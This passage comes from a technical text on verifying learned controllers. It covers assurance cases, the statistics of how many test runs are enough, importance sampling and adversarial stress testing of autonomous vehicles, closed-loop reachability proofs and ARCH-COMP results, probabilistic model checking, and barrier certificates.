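An assurance case starts with a claim about safety and breaks it into smaller claims until specific evidence can support each one. This argument is needed because a list of passed tests doesn't show why those tests were the right ones or what would follow if an assumption were false. Many engineers draw the argument as a diagram in *Goal Structuring Notation*, which has separate shapes for claims, reasoning, context, assumptions and evidence. Paterson and colleagues add reusable patterns with blanks for the details of each system. They warn that reusing a pattern inappropriately can be dangerous, since an argument that works for one system may not hold for another.

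Bragg and Habli set out one of the earliest such arguments for RL. Their top claim is that the system is acceptably safe, and they support it with four smaller claims:

- The system is in a safe configuration.
- When it learns something new, it changes its behaviour without creating new hazards.
- If it can't do that, it can switch safely to a fail-safe state.
- The fail-safe state is itself safe.

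They leave the evidence for all four claims to later work, so this is only an outline. The second claim is the hardest to support because it covers behaviour that the system has not learned yet. If the policy is frozen, the other three claims still apply, but the second matters only when developers install a new version, which they can test beforehand.

Sivakumar's thesis gives an example of a completed case for the Quanser QCar, a scale-model car that had learned to cross a four-way junction without traffic lights while up to three other cars approached. Sivakumar did a hazard analysis based on the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 and set two safety goals, to prevent collisions and to prevent unintended acceleration. She then applied stages 1, 2 and 6 of AMLAS to the finished policy and produced ten supporting documents and three linked arguments.

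The structure makes each requirement easy to trace, so the weaknesses are also easy to find. One requirement is that the car avoid collisions at least 96% of the time. The case does not derive this figure from the hazard analysis, and the figure would allow a collision in up to one crossing in 25. That might be acceptable for model cars in a laboratory, but the case describes the hazard as a collision that causes life-threatening injuries. Another requirement is that the car "shall perform as expected" in every situation within its operating environment, which no test could show it had failed to do. A third depends on whether the car is using a more cautious strategy than the other cars, although it has no information about their strategies.

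The case also cites little evidence. Each of the other cars could be cautious or aggressive and had five possible speeds, while the learned car could turn left, turn right or go straight on. If those choices could combine freely, three other cars would give 3 × 10³, or 3,000, combinations. The cited results cover four scenarios, and four successes can't establish a 96% success rate. Sivakumar left out stages 3 to 5 (training data, learning and verification) because the policy already existed, but those stages would have produced much of the missing evidence.

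An assurance case can therefore look complete and still fail to support its main claim, even if it is very long. Sivakumar mentions an air traffic control case of more than 500 pages that refers to about 400 other documents, and few people could check all of it by reading.

One way to test a case is to look for *defeaters*, specific reasons why a claim might be false even though the evidence appears to support it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) provides general templates for them. In the delivery vehicle's case, an obvious defeater for the claim "the vehicle spends no more than 20 steps in unsafe zones on any mission" is that the evidence gives only an average, 15.51 steps. A reviewer could easily miss that gap in a table of results with a tick beside the figure, but would probably notice it if they had to explain how the figure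 supports the claim.

Defeaters can also apply to safety mechanisms. *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions* (Eilers, Burton and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor that compares the actions of several separately trained agents and treats disagreement as a sign that the situation is unfamiliar. One defeater is that the agents may disagree because two actions are equally good, such as passing an obstacle on the left or right. The monitor therefore subtracts the amount of disagreement measured in the most similar familiar situation, so that only the extra disagreement counts as a warning.

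Eilers and colleagues also describe a proposal to measure confidence in a case by how many of its possible defeaters the engineers have ruled out. This measure is weak because a team that thinks of only three defeaters and rules them all out gets a perfect score. For the vessel, a team might rule out a slow valve, a worn pump and a late sensor reading, but never consider that foam on the liquid could make the gauge read too low. V1 would then appear to hold in every test that relied on that gauge. Somebody who knows how the liquid behaves should therefore review the case before the controller goes into use.

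## How much can testing show?

Testing can show that a controller fails less often than some limit, but the number of runs needed grows as the limit gets stricter. A few thousand runs without a failure support a limit of one failure in a thousand runs, while a limit of one in a million takes about three million. Few physical machines can do that many runs, so engineers turn to simulators and to methods that make rare failures happen more often. The accuracy of the results then depends on how closely the simulator matches the real system.

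### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose a frozen policy fails with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent. It gets through *n* runs without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show at 95% confidence that the failure probability is below *p*, engineers choose *n* so that a policy failing that often would have at most a 5% chance of a clean record:

$$(1-p)^n\le 0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

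| Failure probability to rule out | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 |

The answer is always close to 3/*p*. The 95% means that the test would wrongly pass a policy at the limit no more than one time in 20, not that this particular policy has a 95% probability of being safe.

Small tests therefore rule out only high failure rates. Senczyszyn and colleagues' drone made 20 flights without a failure in a 2.25 m/s wind, which rules out only failure rates above 14%. In a 4.5 m/s wind it failed once in 20 flights, which raises the bound to 22%. Showing that Sivakumar's model car meets her 96% target would take 74 crossings without a failure.

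A rule that allows no failures also rejects many good controllers. If the limit is one failure in 1,000 runs, a controller that fails once in 2,000 has half the allowed failure rate, yet it has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 runs. Engineers can allow some failures if they run more tests. Allowing one failure in about 4,740 runs, or five in about 10,500, gives the same confidence as allowing none in 2,995. They have to set the number of allowed failures before they start, or they could keep testing until the total looked good.

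The count starts again at zero after every retraining. Repeated attempts also weaken the test. If ten retrainings don't improve the controller and every version fails exactly as often as the limit allows, there is a 40% chance that at least one of the ten will pass.

### What does consistency add?

These numbers apply to one mix of conditions. If engineers spread 2,995 clean runs evenly over 20 operating cells, each cell gets about 150, which is only enough to show that the failure probability in that cell is below about 2%. To show that it is below one in 1,000 in every cell, they need at least 2,995 clean runs in each, or 59,900 in total.

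Whether that is enough depends on how the team uses the results. If the controller goes into service only when all 20 cells pass without a failure, 2,995 runs per cell are enough, because a controller with even one bad cell has at most a 5% chance of being approved. If the team instead approves cells one at a time and uses the controller wherever it passed, each bad cell has its own 5% chance of being approved. If all 20 were bad, the chance of wrongly approving at least one would be 64%.

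The usual remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the 5% among the cells, so each gets 0.25%:

$$n\ge\frac{\ln(0.05/20)}{\ln(1-0.001)}\approx 5{,}989$$

That makes 119,780 runs in total. The team can then make a separate claim about each cell and be 95% confident that all the claims are true.

The heated vessel from the previous section has nine cells and a limit of one bad batch in 10,000. Even under the all-or-nothing rule, demonstrating that limit takes 29,956 clean batches in each cell, or about 270 years of production at 1,000 batches a year, so nobody can do it by running the plant. The requirement that 99% of batches finish on time needs only 299 clean batches per cell, which the plant could complete in under three years.

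### Did the delivery vehicle pass?

When a test produces both successes and failures, engineers can calculate a *confidence interval*, a range of success rates that are reasonably compatible with the results. One standard formula, the Wilson interval, uses the observed rate *p̂*, the number of runs *n* and, for 95% confidence, *z* = 1.96:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

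Applied to the verification results that Imrie and colleagues report for their vehicle, it gives:

| | Result | 95% interval | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal, random missions | 304 of 500 | 56.5% to 65.0% | at least 60% |
| Reached the goal, starting near the obstacle | 144 of 250 | 51.4% to 63.6% | at least 60% |
| Collided, random missions | 27 of 500 | 3.7% to 7.7% | no more than 10% |
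| Collided, starting near the obstacle | 19 of 250 | 4.9% to 11.6% | no more than 10% |

Both intervals for reaching the goal include 60%, so neither set of missions shows whether the vehicle meets the requirement. Imrie and colleagues say the vehicle cannot meet the 60% target when it starts near the obstacle, but 144 successes in 250 missions are not enough to establish that. They were still right to send the policy back, since developers have to show that a requirement holds. The random missions support the claim that the vehicle stays within the 10% collision limit, but the missions near the obstacle don't, because the interval around their 7.6% collision rate extends above 10%.

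Adding the developers' own 1,000 missions would give 906 successes in 1,500 and an interval of about 58% to 63%, which still includes 60%. Model checking gave 60.4% with no interval, but the team had estimated the model's probabilities from 5,000 missions, so the figure also has sampling error. A direct count of 60.4% over 5,000 missions would have an interval of about 59% to 62%.

The vehicle is hard to judge because its success rate is so close to the 60% threshold. If its true success rate is 60.8%, the team would need about 10,000 missions to have even a 50% chance of showing that it exceeds 60%. If the rate were 70%, about 140 missions would give them an 80% chance. Improving a marginal controller can take much less effort than testing it.

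### How far would a car have to drive?

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, applied this kind of arithmetic to self-driving cars. American drivers had caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show that an autonomous fleet is *better* than that, its developers need enough miles for the difference to stand out from chance:

$$n=\lambda_{\text{new}}\left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta}}{\lambda_{\text{human}}-\lambda_{\text{new}}}\right)^2$$

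Here *λ* is the rate of deaths per mile. At 95% confidence *z*₁₋α is 1.645, and *z*₁₋β is 0.842 if the developers want an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. The results depend heavily on what they want to show:

| What the miles should show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
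| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Rate 20% lower than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. If the cars were only 5% safer than people, the distance would rise to 215 billion miles. The death rate for human drivers also changes in the meantime, and was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving cannot establish safety before release, and that developers need other methods, such as simulation and accelerated testing, which may still leave some uncertainty.

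Ten years later, one fleet has almost reached the shortest of the distances for deaths. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five US metropolitan areas, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It counts 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than its benchmark for human drivers in the same places, or about 3 crashes instead of the expected 58. Evidence on injuries of any severity came much sooner. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a comparison that found an 80% lower rate after 7.1 million miles, which fits RAND's calculation that a few million miles can provide some evidence about injuries.

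This doesn't refute the RAND argument, because Waymo collected these miles while carrying passengers, after it had decided that the cars were ready. The company calls the crash data retrospective and bases its release decisions on a safety case. The figures also don't settle whether the cars cause more deaths than human drivers. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271.3 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of showing that the cars are no worse. Waymo's summary also groups deaths with serious injuries.

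The average also combines very different results. There were 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404, but 88 front-to-rear crashes, compared with an expected 169. Injury crashes overall were reduced by 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles. None of the cities gets much snow, so a fleet that moved to a snowy city would start a new operating cell with almost no evidence. Quartz (2026) also reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped.

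### Making rare failures common

Simulated runs are cheap. At the million steps per second that *CRAX* reports on two of its tasks, three million runs of 500 steps would take 25 minutes. A detailed traffic or process simulator runs far more slowly, and an *estimate* needs more runs than a pass or fail result. The typical relative error after *n* random runs is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}$$

so measuring a failure probability of one in a million to within 10% takes about 100 million runs, nearly all of which are uneventful.

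*Importance sampling* avoids much of this waste. Engineers make dangerous conditions more common in the simulator, then give each failure a smaller weight to compensate. If *x* is everything random that happens in a run, *P*(*x*) is its real probability and *q*(*x*) its probability in the altered simulator, the estimate is

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[x_i\text{ fails}]\;\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

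where 𝟙 equals 1 for a failed run and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that one batch in 100,000 in the heated vessel has an extreme pressure surge, and that half of those batches overflow. Engineers make surges 10,000 times as common in the simulator, so that one batch in ten has one. In 1,000 simulated batches, they see about 100 surges and 50 overflows. Each overflow counts as 1/10,000 of a failure, so the estimated overflow rate is 50 ÷ 10,000 ÷ 1,000, or 5 in a million, which matches the true rate. Ordinary simulation would need about 10 million batches to produce 50 overflows.

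The method works only if the altered simulator can still produce every kind of failure, a condition that *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) states formally. If foam can also make the vessel overflow but the altered simulator never produces foam, the estimate omits those overflows. The engineers get no warning, because the 50 overflows they did see are consistent with one another and give a narrow interval. If the altered simulator does produce foam but much too rarely, the estimate will usually be too low and will jump when a single heavily weighted failure occurs.

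Engineers often don't know in advance which conditions to make more common. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) describes a standard way to find out, the *cross-entropy method*. For the vessel, it would go like this:

1. Simulate ordinary batches and keep the tenth with the highest peak level, say above 3.4 metres.
2. Fit a new distribution of pressures and liquid thicknesses to those batches.
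3. Simulate from the new distribution and again keep the highest tenth, which might now be above 3.7 metres.
4. Repeat until many batches pass 4 metres, then estimate the failure probability with the weights.

The estimates become less stable when the controller can fail in several separate ways. At step 2, the method might fit its distribution to batches with surging pressure and gradually stop simulating a rarer problem with thick liquid.

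Recent work tries to cover several kinds of failure by sampling from a mixture of distributions. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) does this in stages and reports accurate estimates for probabilities from one in 100 down to one in 100,000. Its advantage over two competing methods grew as the failures became rarer. However, those results came from numerical examples, and failure probabilities can be harder to estimate for a controller. If two disturbances change every second, a four-hour batch in the vessel contains 28,800 random numbers, and only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations may be dangerous.

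*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) estimates how much of a set of starting states leads to failure, when the system is supposed to stay safe from all of them. Its estimator has an error bound that holds for a finite number of samples, which is more useful to a safety engineer than a proof that the estimate is right with infinitely many samples.

### How Feng and colleagues sped up vehicle testing

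Feng, Sun and colleagues gave the best-known reply to the mileage problem in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023). They used RL to control the traffic around the car under test. First they used recorded human driving to build a model of ordinary traffic that gives the probability of each manoeuvre by each surrounding vehicle. Then they trained a neural network to choose when to make a nearby vehicle more likely to do something dangerous, such as cutting in. The traffic behaves normally at all other times. Finally, they weighted each crash by the ratio of its probability in ordinary traffic to its probability in the altered traffic, as in any importance sampling.

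Ordinary RL performed poorly at this because very few moments in traffic affect whether a crash happens. Dense RL trains only on those moments and discards the rest. In one highway experiment, it discarded 99.3% of the time steps.

In 234 million ordinary simulated tests of 400 metres each, the car crashed 1.58 times per 10 million tests. In the altered traffic it crashed about 3 times per 1,000, roughly 20,000 times as often. To get within 30% of the true rate at 90% confidence, ordinary testing needs about 30 crashes, and therefore 190 million tests. The altered traffic needed 91,000 tests on average, about 2,100 times fewer. The reduction in tests is smaller than the increase in crashes because the crashes carry unequal weights, so each one adds less information.

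Feng and colleagues also drove a real car around two test tracks while a computer added simulated vehicles to what the car perceived. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on a highway track and 117 on an urban one. Reaching it in ordinary traffic would have taken an estimated 25 million and 21 million tests, respectively, over 100,000 times as many.

The simulated results are more convincing than the track results because they could be checked against 234 million ordinary tests. The check was necessary because, when the researchers trained the traffic with a simpler scheme, its crash rate rose sharply during training but the final estimate was too low. Looking for the same error on a test track would have meant running 25 million laps, which was not feasible.

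They call their estimates unbiased, meaning that the estimates agree on average with the traffic model. The estimates leave out anything that drivers do elsewhere but never did in the recordings. The experiments varied mainly the movements of other vehicles and the shape of the road, so the results don't cover crashes caused by heavy rain on a sensor. Accelerated testing greatly reduces the test distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but someone still has to show that the model includes the dangers that matter.

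### Finding failures without measuring how common they are

Other methods search for failures and make no attempt to estimate their total probability. *Adaptive stress testing*, which Lee and colleagues used on prototypes of ACAS X, treats the search as an RL problem:

1. The simulator starts an encounter with the controller in charge of its own aircraft.
2. At each step, a search algorithm chooses the disturbances, such as the other aircraft's acceleration.
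3. The algorithm earns the logarithm of the probability of each disturbance, so implausible ones cost it more.
4. If the encounter ends without a collision, it pays a penalty that grows with the distance by which the aircraft missed each other. A collision avoids this penalty.
5. The algorithm uses the scores to choose better disturbances in the next encounter.

Adding the logarithms gives the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence, so the highest-scoring sequence that ends in a collision is also the most likely one. Engineers can study it and decide whether to change the controller. But they can't infer from it how often collisions happen, because many less likely sequences could add up to a larger risk.

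In a separate experiment, Feng and colleagues similarly rewarded a network with 20 points for every crash and let it control the eight vehicles nearest the car. In one case, three of them boxed the car in until it crashed. The results were not weighted by how likely such behaviour is, so they don't give a crash rate for real traffic.

A search like this can keep returning to a failure it has already found, and the Go results show how incomplete a search can be. Beard and Baheri (2022), in *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems*, tried to improve coverage by tracking how well each part of the problem had been learned. They also combined rough simulators that need little compute with more accurate ones. They tested the method in a small grid world where an adversary intercepts another agent, so the results are weak evidence about a full-size controller.

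Here is what each approach gives an engineer:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Random runs in realistic proportions | Failure probability, with an interval |
| Importance sampling, including the cross-entropy method | Failure probability, if the samples reach every kind of failure |
| Altered traffic with weights (Feng and colleagues) | Crash probability in the modelled traffic |
| Adaptive stress testing | Examples of likely failures |
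| Search for crashes without weights | Examples of failures |
| Fixed list of test scenarios | Pass or fail in each scenario |

*A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) contrasts testing chosen scenarios with counting miles driven. Scenarios are easy to repeat after every retraining, but engineers can turn the results into a failure probability only if they know how often each scenario occurs and whether the list is complete. A sensible order is to search for failures, fix those found, and then estimate how often the remaining failures occur.

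### The simulation gap

All of these methods measure failures in a simulator, or on a track with simulated traffic. Let *δ* be the largest difference between the probabilities that the simulator and the real system give to any one event. Then

$$p_{\text{real}}\le p_{\text{sim}}+\delta$$

Three million simulated runs without a failure can show that the failure probability in simulation is below one in a million. But if engineers can establish only that *δ* is below one in 1,000, the upper bound on the real failure probability is just over one in 1,000. Measuring *δ* to one part in a million would take at least as many physical runs as testing the controller directly, so engineers have to rely on physical knowledge of the machine as well as test results.

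A small error in the simulator can hide a serious failure. The heated vessel's requirements leave only 2 seconds to spare in the worst surge. Suppose the simulated valve closes in 12 seconds, but the real one is worn and takes 15. A policy that waits until the level reaches 3.8 metres before closing the valve could pass a million simulated batches and then let the level go out of range in the first full surge at the plant.

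To validate a simulator, engineers usually begin with its parts. They measure how long the valve takes to respond, how much liquid the pump delivers and how far the sensor lags, and compare each measurement with the simulated value. They then record the commands and disturbances from a real batch, replay them in the simulator and compare the simulated liquid level with the real one. Some recordings must not be used to adjust the simulator, because a good match on the recordings used for adjustment shows only that the engineers adjusted it well. Finally, they run the controller on both the real system and the simulator, because small errors can accumulate in a closed loop. A match in one operating cell is weak evidence of a match in another, since a friction value that is right for thin liquid may be wrong for thick liquid.

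*Domain randomisation* makes a policy less sensitive to errors that remain. The developers vary the simulator's uncertain values between training runs, for instance by drawing the valve's closing time from a range of 10 to 18 seconds. A policy trained with slow valves can learn to start closing them earlier. This resembles the robust MDP, except that training usually maximises the average result over the range rather than the worst case, so a policy can still do badly with the slowest valves if they are rare in training. If the developers make the range very wide to be safe, the policy may be needlessly cautious in a plant whose valves work well.

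The best-known measurements of randomisation's effect come from a robot hand that learned in simulation to turn a block to a series of target positions. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (OpenAI, 2018) reports how many targets in a row the hand reached before it failed, up to 50. A policy trained with randomisation had a median of 50 in simulation and 13 on the physical hand. One trained without it had a median of 0 on the physical hand. Randomisation therefore made the policy work on the physical hand, but a large gap between simulated and physical performance remained. The randomised policy's ten physical trials ranged from 1 target to 50, so the simulated median would also have been a poor guide to its consistency.

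Randomised simulators are useful for testing as well as training, provided engineers report results for each part of the range, as they do for operating cells. A policy that fails in 1% of runs might fail in every batch at the one plant in 100 with the slowest valve, so engineers also need to measure the valve at each site.

Physical runs are often more useful for checking the simulator than for counting successes. Thirty batches without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 10%. But each batch also gives a measured peak level to compare with the simulator's prediction. If the differences have a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, thirty batches are enough to estimate the simulator's average error to within about 2 centimetres, and the engineers can then check whether the vessel's safety margin covers it.

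## What can be proved about a learned controller?

Testing covers only the runs engineers carry out, while a proof covers every run that a mathematical model allows. A *closed-loop proof* typically shows that the system never leaves a set of safe states, whatever the allowed starting state or disturbance. Engineers can prove this for some networks with a few hundred neurons that control systems with up to a dozen state variables. But the proofs apply only to the model, and often only to a narrow range of starting states.

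### A proof by hand

The controller of the heated vessel has to keep the liquid level between 2 and 4 metres. Let *e* be the level's distance above 3 metres, so the safe set runs from −1 to 1. Suppose the controller acts every five seconds and removes 5% of the deviation each time, while surges in the supply add a disturbance *w*:

$$e_{t+1}=0.95\,e_t+w_t,\qquad |w_t|\le 0.05$$

The worst surge raises the level by 1 centimetre a second, which gives the limit of 0.05 metres per step. This crude model ignores the time the valves take to close.

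If *e* is between −1 and 1, then 0.95*e* is between −0.95 and 0.95, and adding *w* gives a result between −1 and 1, so the level is still safe after one step. The same argument applies to every later step. This proof covers infinitely many starting levels and patterns of surges, which no number of test batches could do.

If *w* can reach 0.06, the upper limit becomes 1.01 and the proof fails. The controller is actually unsafe in this case, because 35 steps of the strongest surge (just under three minutes) raise the level from exactly 3 metres to above 4 metres.

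A proof can also fail when the controller is safe. Suppose the limit on *w* is again 0.05, and a program treats the state and the action as independent. It uses a range of −1 to 1 for *e*, and a range of −0.05 to 0.05 for both *w* and the change in level caused by the action. The three upper limits add up to 1.10, which would mean an overflow. But the level could get that high only if the controller added liquid when the vessel was already at 4 metres, and this policy never does that.

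This false alarm comes from *over-approximation*, which means that the program calculates a set containing every state the system can reach and some that it can't. The program therefore never misses a danger, but over-approximation can make a good controller impossible to verify. The error also grows with time. When the level starts at exactly 3 metres, the program's limit after 100 steps is 130 metres from the target, although the real level stays within 1 metre of it.

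### Reachability analysis

*Reachability analysis* automates this kind of calculation for neural networks. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial, describes the basic method, which goes like this for a safety requirement:

1. Take the set of all allowed starting states, usually a box with a lower and upper limit for each variable.
2. Calculate limits on where the network and the physical equations together can take the system in one step, from anywhere in the box.
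3. Use those limits as the box for the next step, and repeat until the end of the period.
4. Check that none of the boxes overlaps the unsafe states.

If the check succeeds, no run of the model can break the requirement during that period. If it fails, the result is inconclusive unless the program also finds an actual run that breaks the requirement. Unlike the hand proof for the vessel, the guarantee usually covers only that period. The method also assumes that engineers know the physical equations and the limits on the disturbances, and that the policy is frozen.

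Early tools often passed limits on the network's output to a separate program that handled the physical equations. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) reports that these tools frequently had large over-approximation errors. Newer tools reduce the error by tracking how the action depends on the state. For the vessel, a tool that records "the action is −0.05*e*" instead of "the action is between −0.05 and 0.05" gets the exact answer. A neural network is rarely that simple, so the tool bounds its output between two linear functions of the state, and some error remains.

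Splitting the box into smaller pieces reduces the error further. If *w* is now at most 0.04, treating state and action as independent gives an upper limit of 1.09. If the program instead divides the range of *e* into ten slices and handles each separately, the limit drops to 1.00 and the proof succeeds. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes CLIPPER, a method that can split the state at any time step, not just at the start, and can also split the range of a neuron inside the network. With the number of pieces held at 96, splitting at later steps as well made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller on two tasks.

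The computation needed for splitting grows quickly with the number of variables. Dividing each variable's range into ten gives 10,000 boxes for a system with four variables and a trillion for one with twelve. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) tries to reduce this work by also calculating backwards, so that the forward and backward calculations can meet.

An annual competition shows how far the tools have got. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe four tools applied to twelve benchmarks. These are the times, in seconds, that three of the tools took to prove some of the requirements:

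| Task | State variables | Hidden neurons | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its distance | 6 | 100 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Simple car reaching a goal | 4 | 500 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Quadrotor holding its altitude | 12 | 192 | 33 | 3,466 | not proved |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary RL | 4 | 128 | 412 | 135 | not proved |
| The same, trained to be robust | 4 | 128 | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
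| Spacecraft docking, RL | 4 | 512 | not proved | no result | not proved |

No network in the competition had more than 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. The set of proved requirements was essentially the same as in 2025, although JuliaReach became much faster on several tasks. Sasaki and colleagues describe RL training for only two of the benchmarks, the obstacle task and the docking task. Most of the other controllers learned by imitating an existing controller. This matters less here than in a test of training methods, because the tools examine the finished network regardless of how it was trained.

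The quadrotor proof shows why the allowed starts need careful checking. The drone may start up to 0.4 metres from its reference position in any direction, and with some initial speed, but it must not be rotating and must be exactly level, which a real drone never is. For the task of balancing a pole on a cart, CORA succeeded only after its team cut the range of each of the four starting variables to 40% of its original size, which leaves under 3% of the original set of starts.

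The docking task sets a speed limit that depends on the distance between the two spacecraft. Simulated runs looked stable, but the reachable set CORA calculated grew out of control, a problem similar to the 130-metre limit for the vessel. JuliaReach could prove that the controller obeyed the speed limit only after the range of starting speeds was halved. Sasaki and colleagues blame the difficulty on the speed limit being nonlinear.

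The obstacle task suggests that developers can make a policy easier to verify by training the network on sets of nearby states instead of single points. CORA needed about 2 seconds to complete the proof for the second controller, which was trained this way, compared with nearly 7 minutes for the first. This is only one pair of controllers, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to other tasks.

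Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on the 2025 version of the benchmarks, with the physical equations converted to discrete time steps. Eight of the twelve requirements appear to hold in that form, and CLIPPER proved six of them. On the simple car, CLIPPER took 79 seconds, CORA took 13 seconds, and an older method from the same family as CLIPPER took four and a half hours. None of the six tools they compared could handle the quadrotor or the docking task in discrete time, although CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the continuous-time version of the quadrotor task in the 2026 competition.

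### Probabilistic model checking

Reachability analysis treats all allowed disturbances alike, however rare they are. *Probabilistic model checking*, which the delivery vehicle's verification team used, accounts for how likely they are. It needs a model with a finite number of states and a known probability for each transition. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) describes how a tool called COOL-MC builds such a model from a trained policy. The tool begins in the starting state, looks up the policy's action, adds every state that could follow, and repeats this for each new state. The result is a *Markov chain*, an MDP in which the policy has fixed every action. A program called Storm then calculates the probability that a run meets the requirement.

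A three-state model of the vessel shows how the calculation works. Each minute, the level is normal, high or out of range. From normal, it becomes high with probability 0.01. From high, it returns to normal with probability 0.9 and goes out of range with probability 0.001. Let *N*ₖ and *H*ₖ be the probabilities of going out of range within *k* minutes, starting from normal and from high:

$$N_k=0.99\,N_{k-1}+0.01\,H_{k-1}$$

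$$H_k=0.9\,N_{k-1}+0.099\,H_{k-1}+0.001$$

Both are zero at *k* = 0. Repeating the calculation 240 times, for a four-hour batch, gives *N* = 0.0026, or about one batch in 380. The vessel's requirement allows one in 10,000, so this controller fails, with a rate 26 times the limit.

The answer is exact for the chain, but its accuracy for the real system depends on the chain's probabilities. To meet the requirement, the probability of going from high to out of range would have to be about 1 in 26,000 per minute instead of 1 in 1,000. Showing that by observation would take about 79,000 minutes in the high state without a failure. A batch spends only about 2.6 minutes there, so the engineers would need 30,000 batches, the same number as for testing the requirement directly. Model checking reduces the testing needed only if the probabilities come from a better source, such as separate tests of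 the valve or accelerated simulation.

The model must also include whatever the requirement refers to. The delivery vehicle's model, for instance, lacked a count of time steps in unsafe zones. *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2020) describes the standard remedy, which pairs each state with a second state that tracks progress towards meeting or breaking the requirement. For the vehicle, the second state would be a counter with 22 values (0 to 20, and "more than 20"), which would multiply the number of states by up to 22.

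Models can become too large to analyse even without such counters. If engineers divided each of the vehicle's 48 sensor readings into ten levels, there would be 10⁴⁸ combinations. The vehicle's simplified model avoids this by recording a few distances instead. But two situations with the same distances can require different actions, so the simplified model may predict the wrong behaviour. Imrie and colleagues recommend checking that a simplified model still captures the important features of the system. They also think building one is useful even if it can't support a proof, because it can show, for instance, that a policy tends to stay close to objects.

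### Certificates

A *certificate* is a mathematical function that makes a claim about a long run follow from a check of a single step. A *barrier function* *B* proves that a system stays safe. It must meet three conditions:

- *B* is zero or less in every allowed starting state.
- *B* is greater than zero in every unsafe state.
- If *B* is zero or less now, it is still zero or less after one step, under every allowed disturbance.

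The system can then never become unsafe, because *B* would have to go above zero at some step, which the conditions rule out. For the vessel, *B* = |*e*| − 1 works, and checking the third condition is the same as the hand proof. The guarantee has no time limit, and errors don't build up from step to step.

We can prove that a system settles at its target by finding a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. Without disturbances, |*e*| is a Lyapunov function for the vessel because it shrinks by 5% at each step. With surges of up to 0.05, |*e*| does not always shrink, so the level may never settle at 3 metres, even though it stays in the safe band.

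A *supermartingale* does a similar job when disturbances are random. It is a score *M* that never goes below zero and whose average after the next step is never higher than its present value. If it starts at *M*₀, then for any level *c*,

$$\Pr\big(M_t\ge c\ \text{ at some time } t\big)\le \frac{M_0}{c}$$

If *M* reached 10,000 times its starting value on more than one run in 10,000, its average would have to rise, which contradicts its definition. To prove that at most one batch in 10,000 goes out of range, the engineers would therefore look for a score that starts at 1 and is at least 10,000 whenever the level is out of range.

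Finding a certificate is the hard part. When researchers can't derive one by hand, they train a second neural network to act as one and then try to prove that it meets the conditions in every relevant state. If they find a state where a condition fails, they can add that state to the training data and try again. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, point out that this moves the verification problem to the second network without removing it. Failing to find a certificate doesn't prove that the controller is unsafe, because training may have missed a suitable function.

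It is hard to say how large a system certificates can handle. Marzari and colleagues note a lack of standard benchmarks for multi-step verification. The ARCH competition partly fills that gap, but only for reachability, the method used by all four of its 2026 tools.

### Extracting a simpler policy

If a network is too complicated to verify, engineers can replace it with a simpler controller that behaves similarly, such as a *decision tree*, which chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no questions about the state. To train the tree, they run the network, record its action in each state, and fit a tree to the record. They then run the tree, add the action the network would have taken in each state the tree reached, and fit the tree again. They do this because the tree's mistakes can take it to states that the network rarely visits.

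Suppose the vessel's engineers extract this tree:

| Deviation from 3 m | Change the controller makes |
|---|---|
| More than 0.5 m above | −0.05 m |
| Within 0.5 m | None |
| More than 0.5 m below | +0.05 m |

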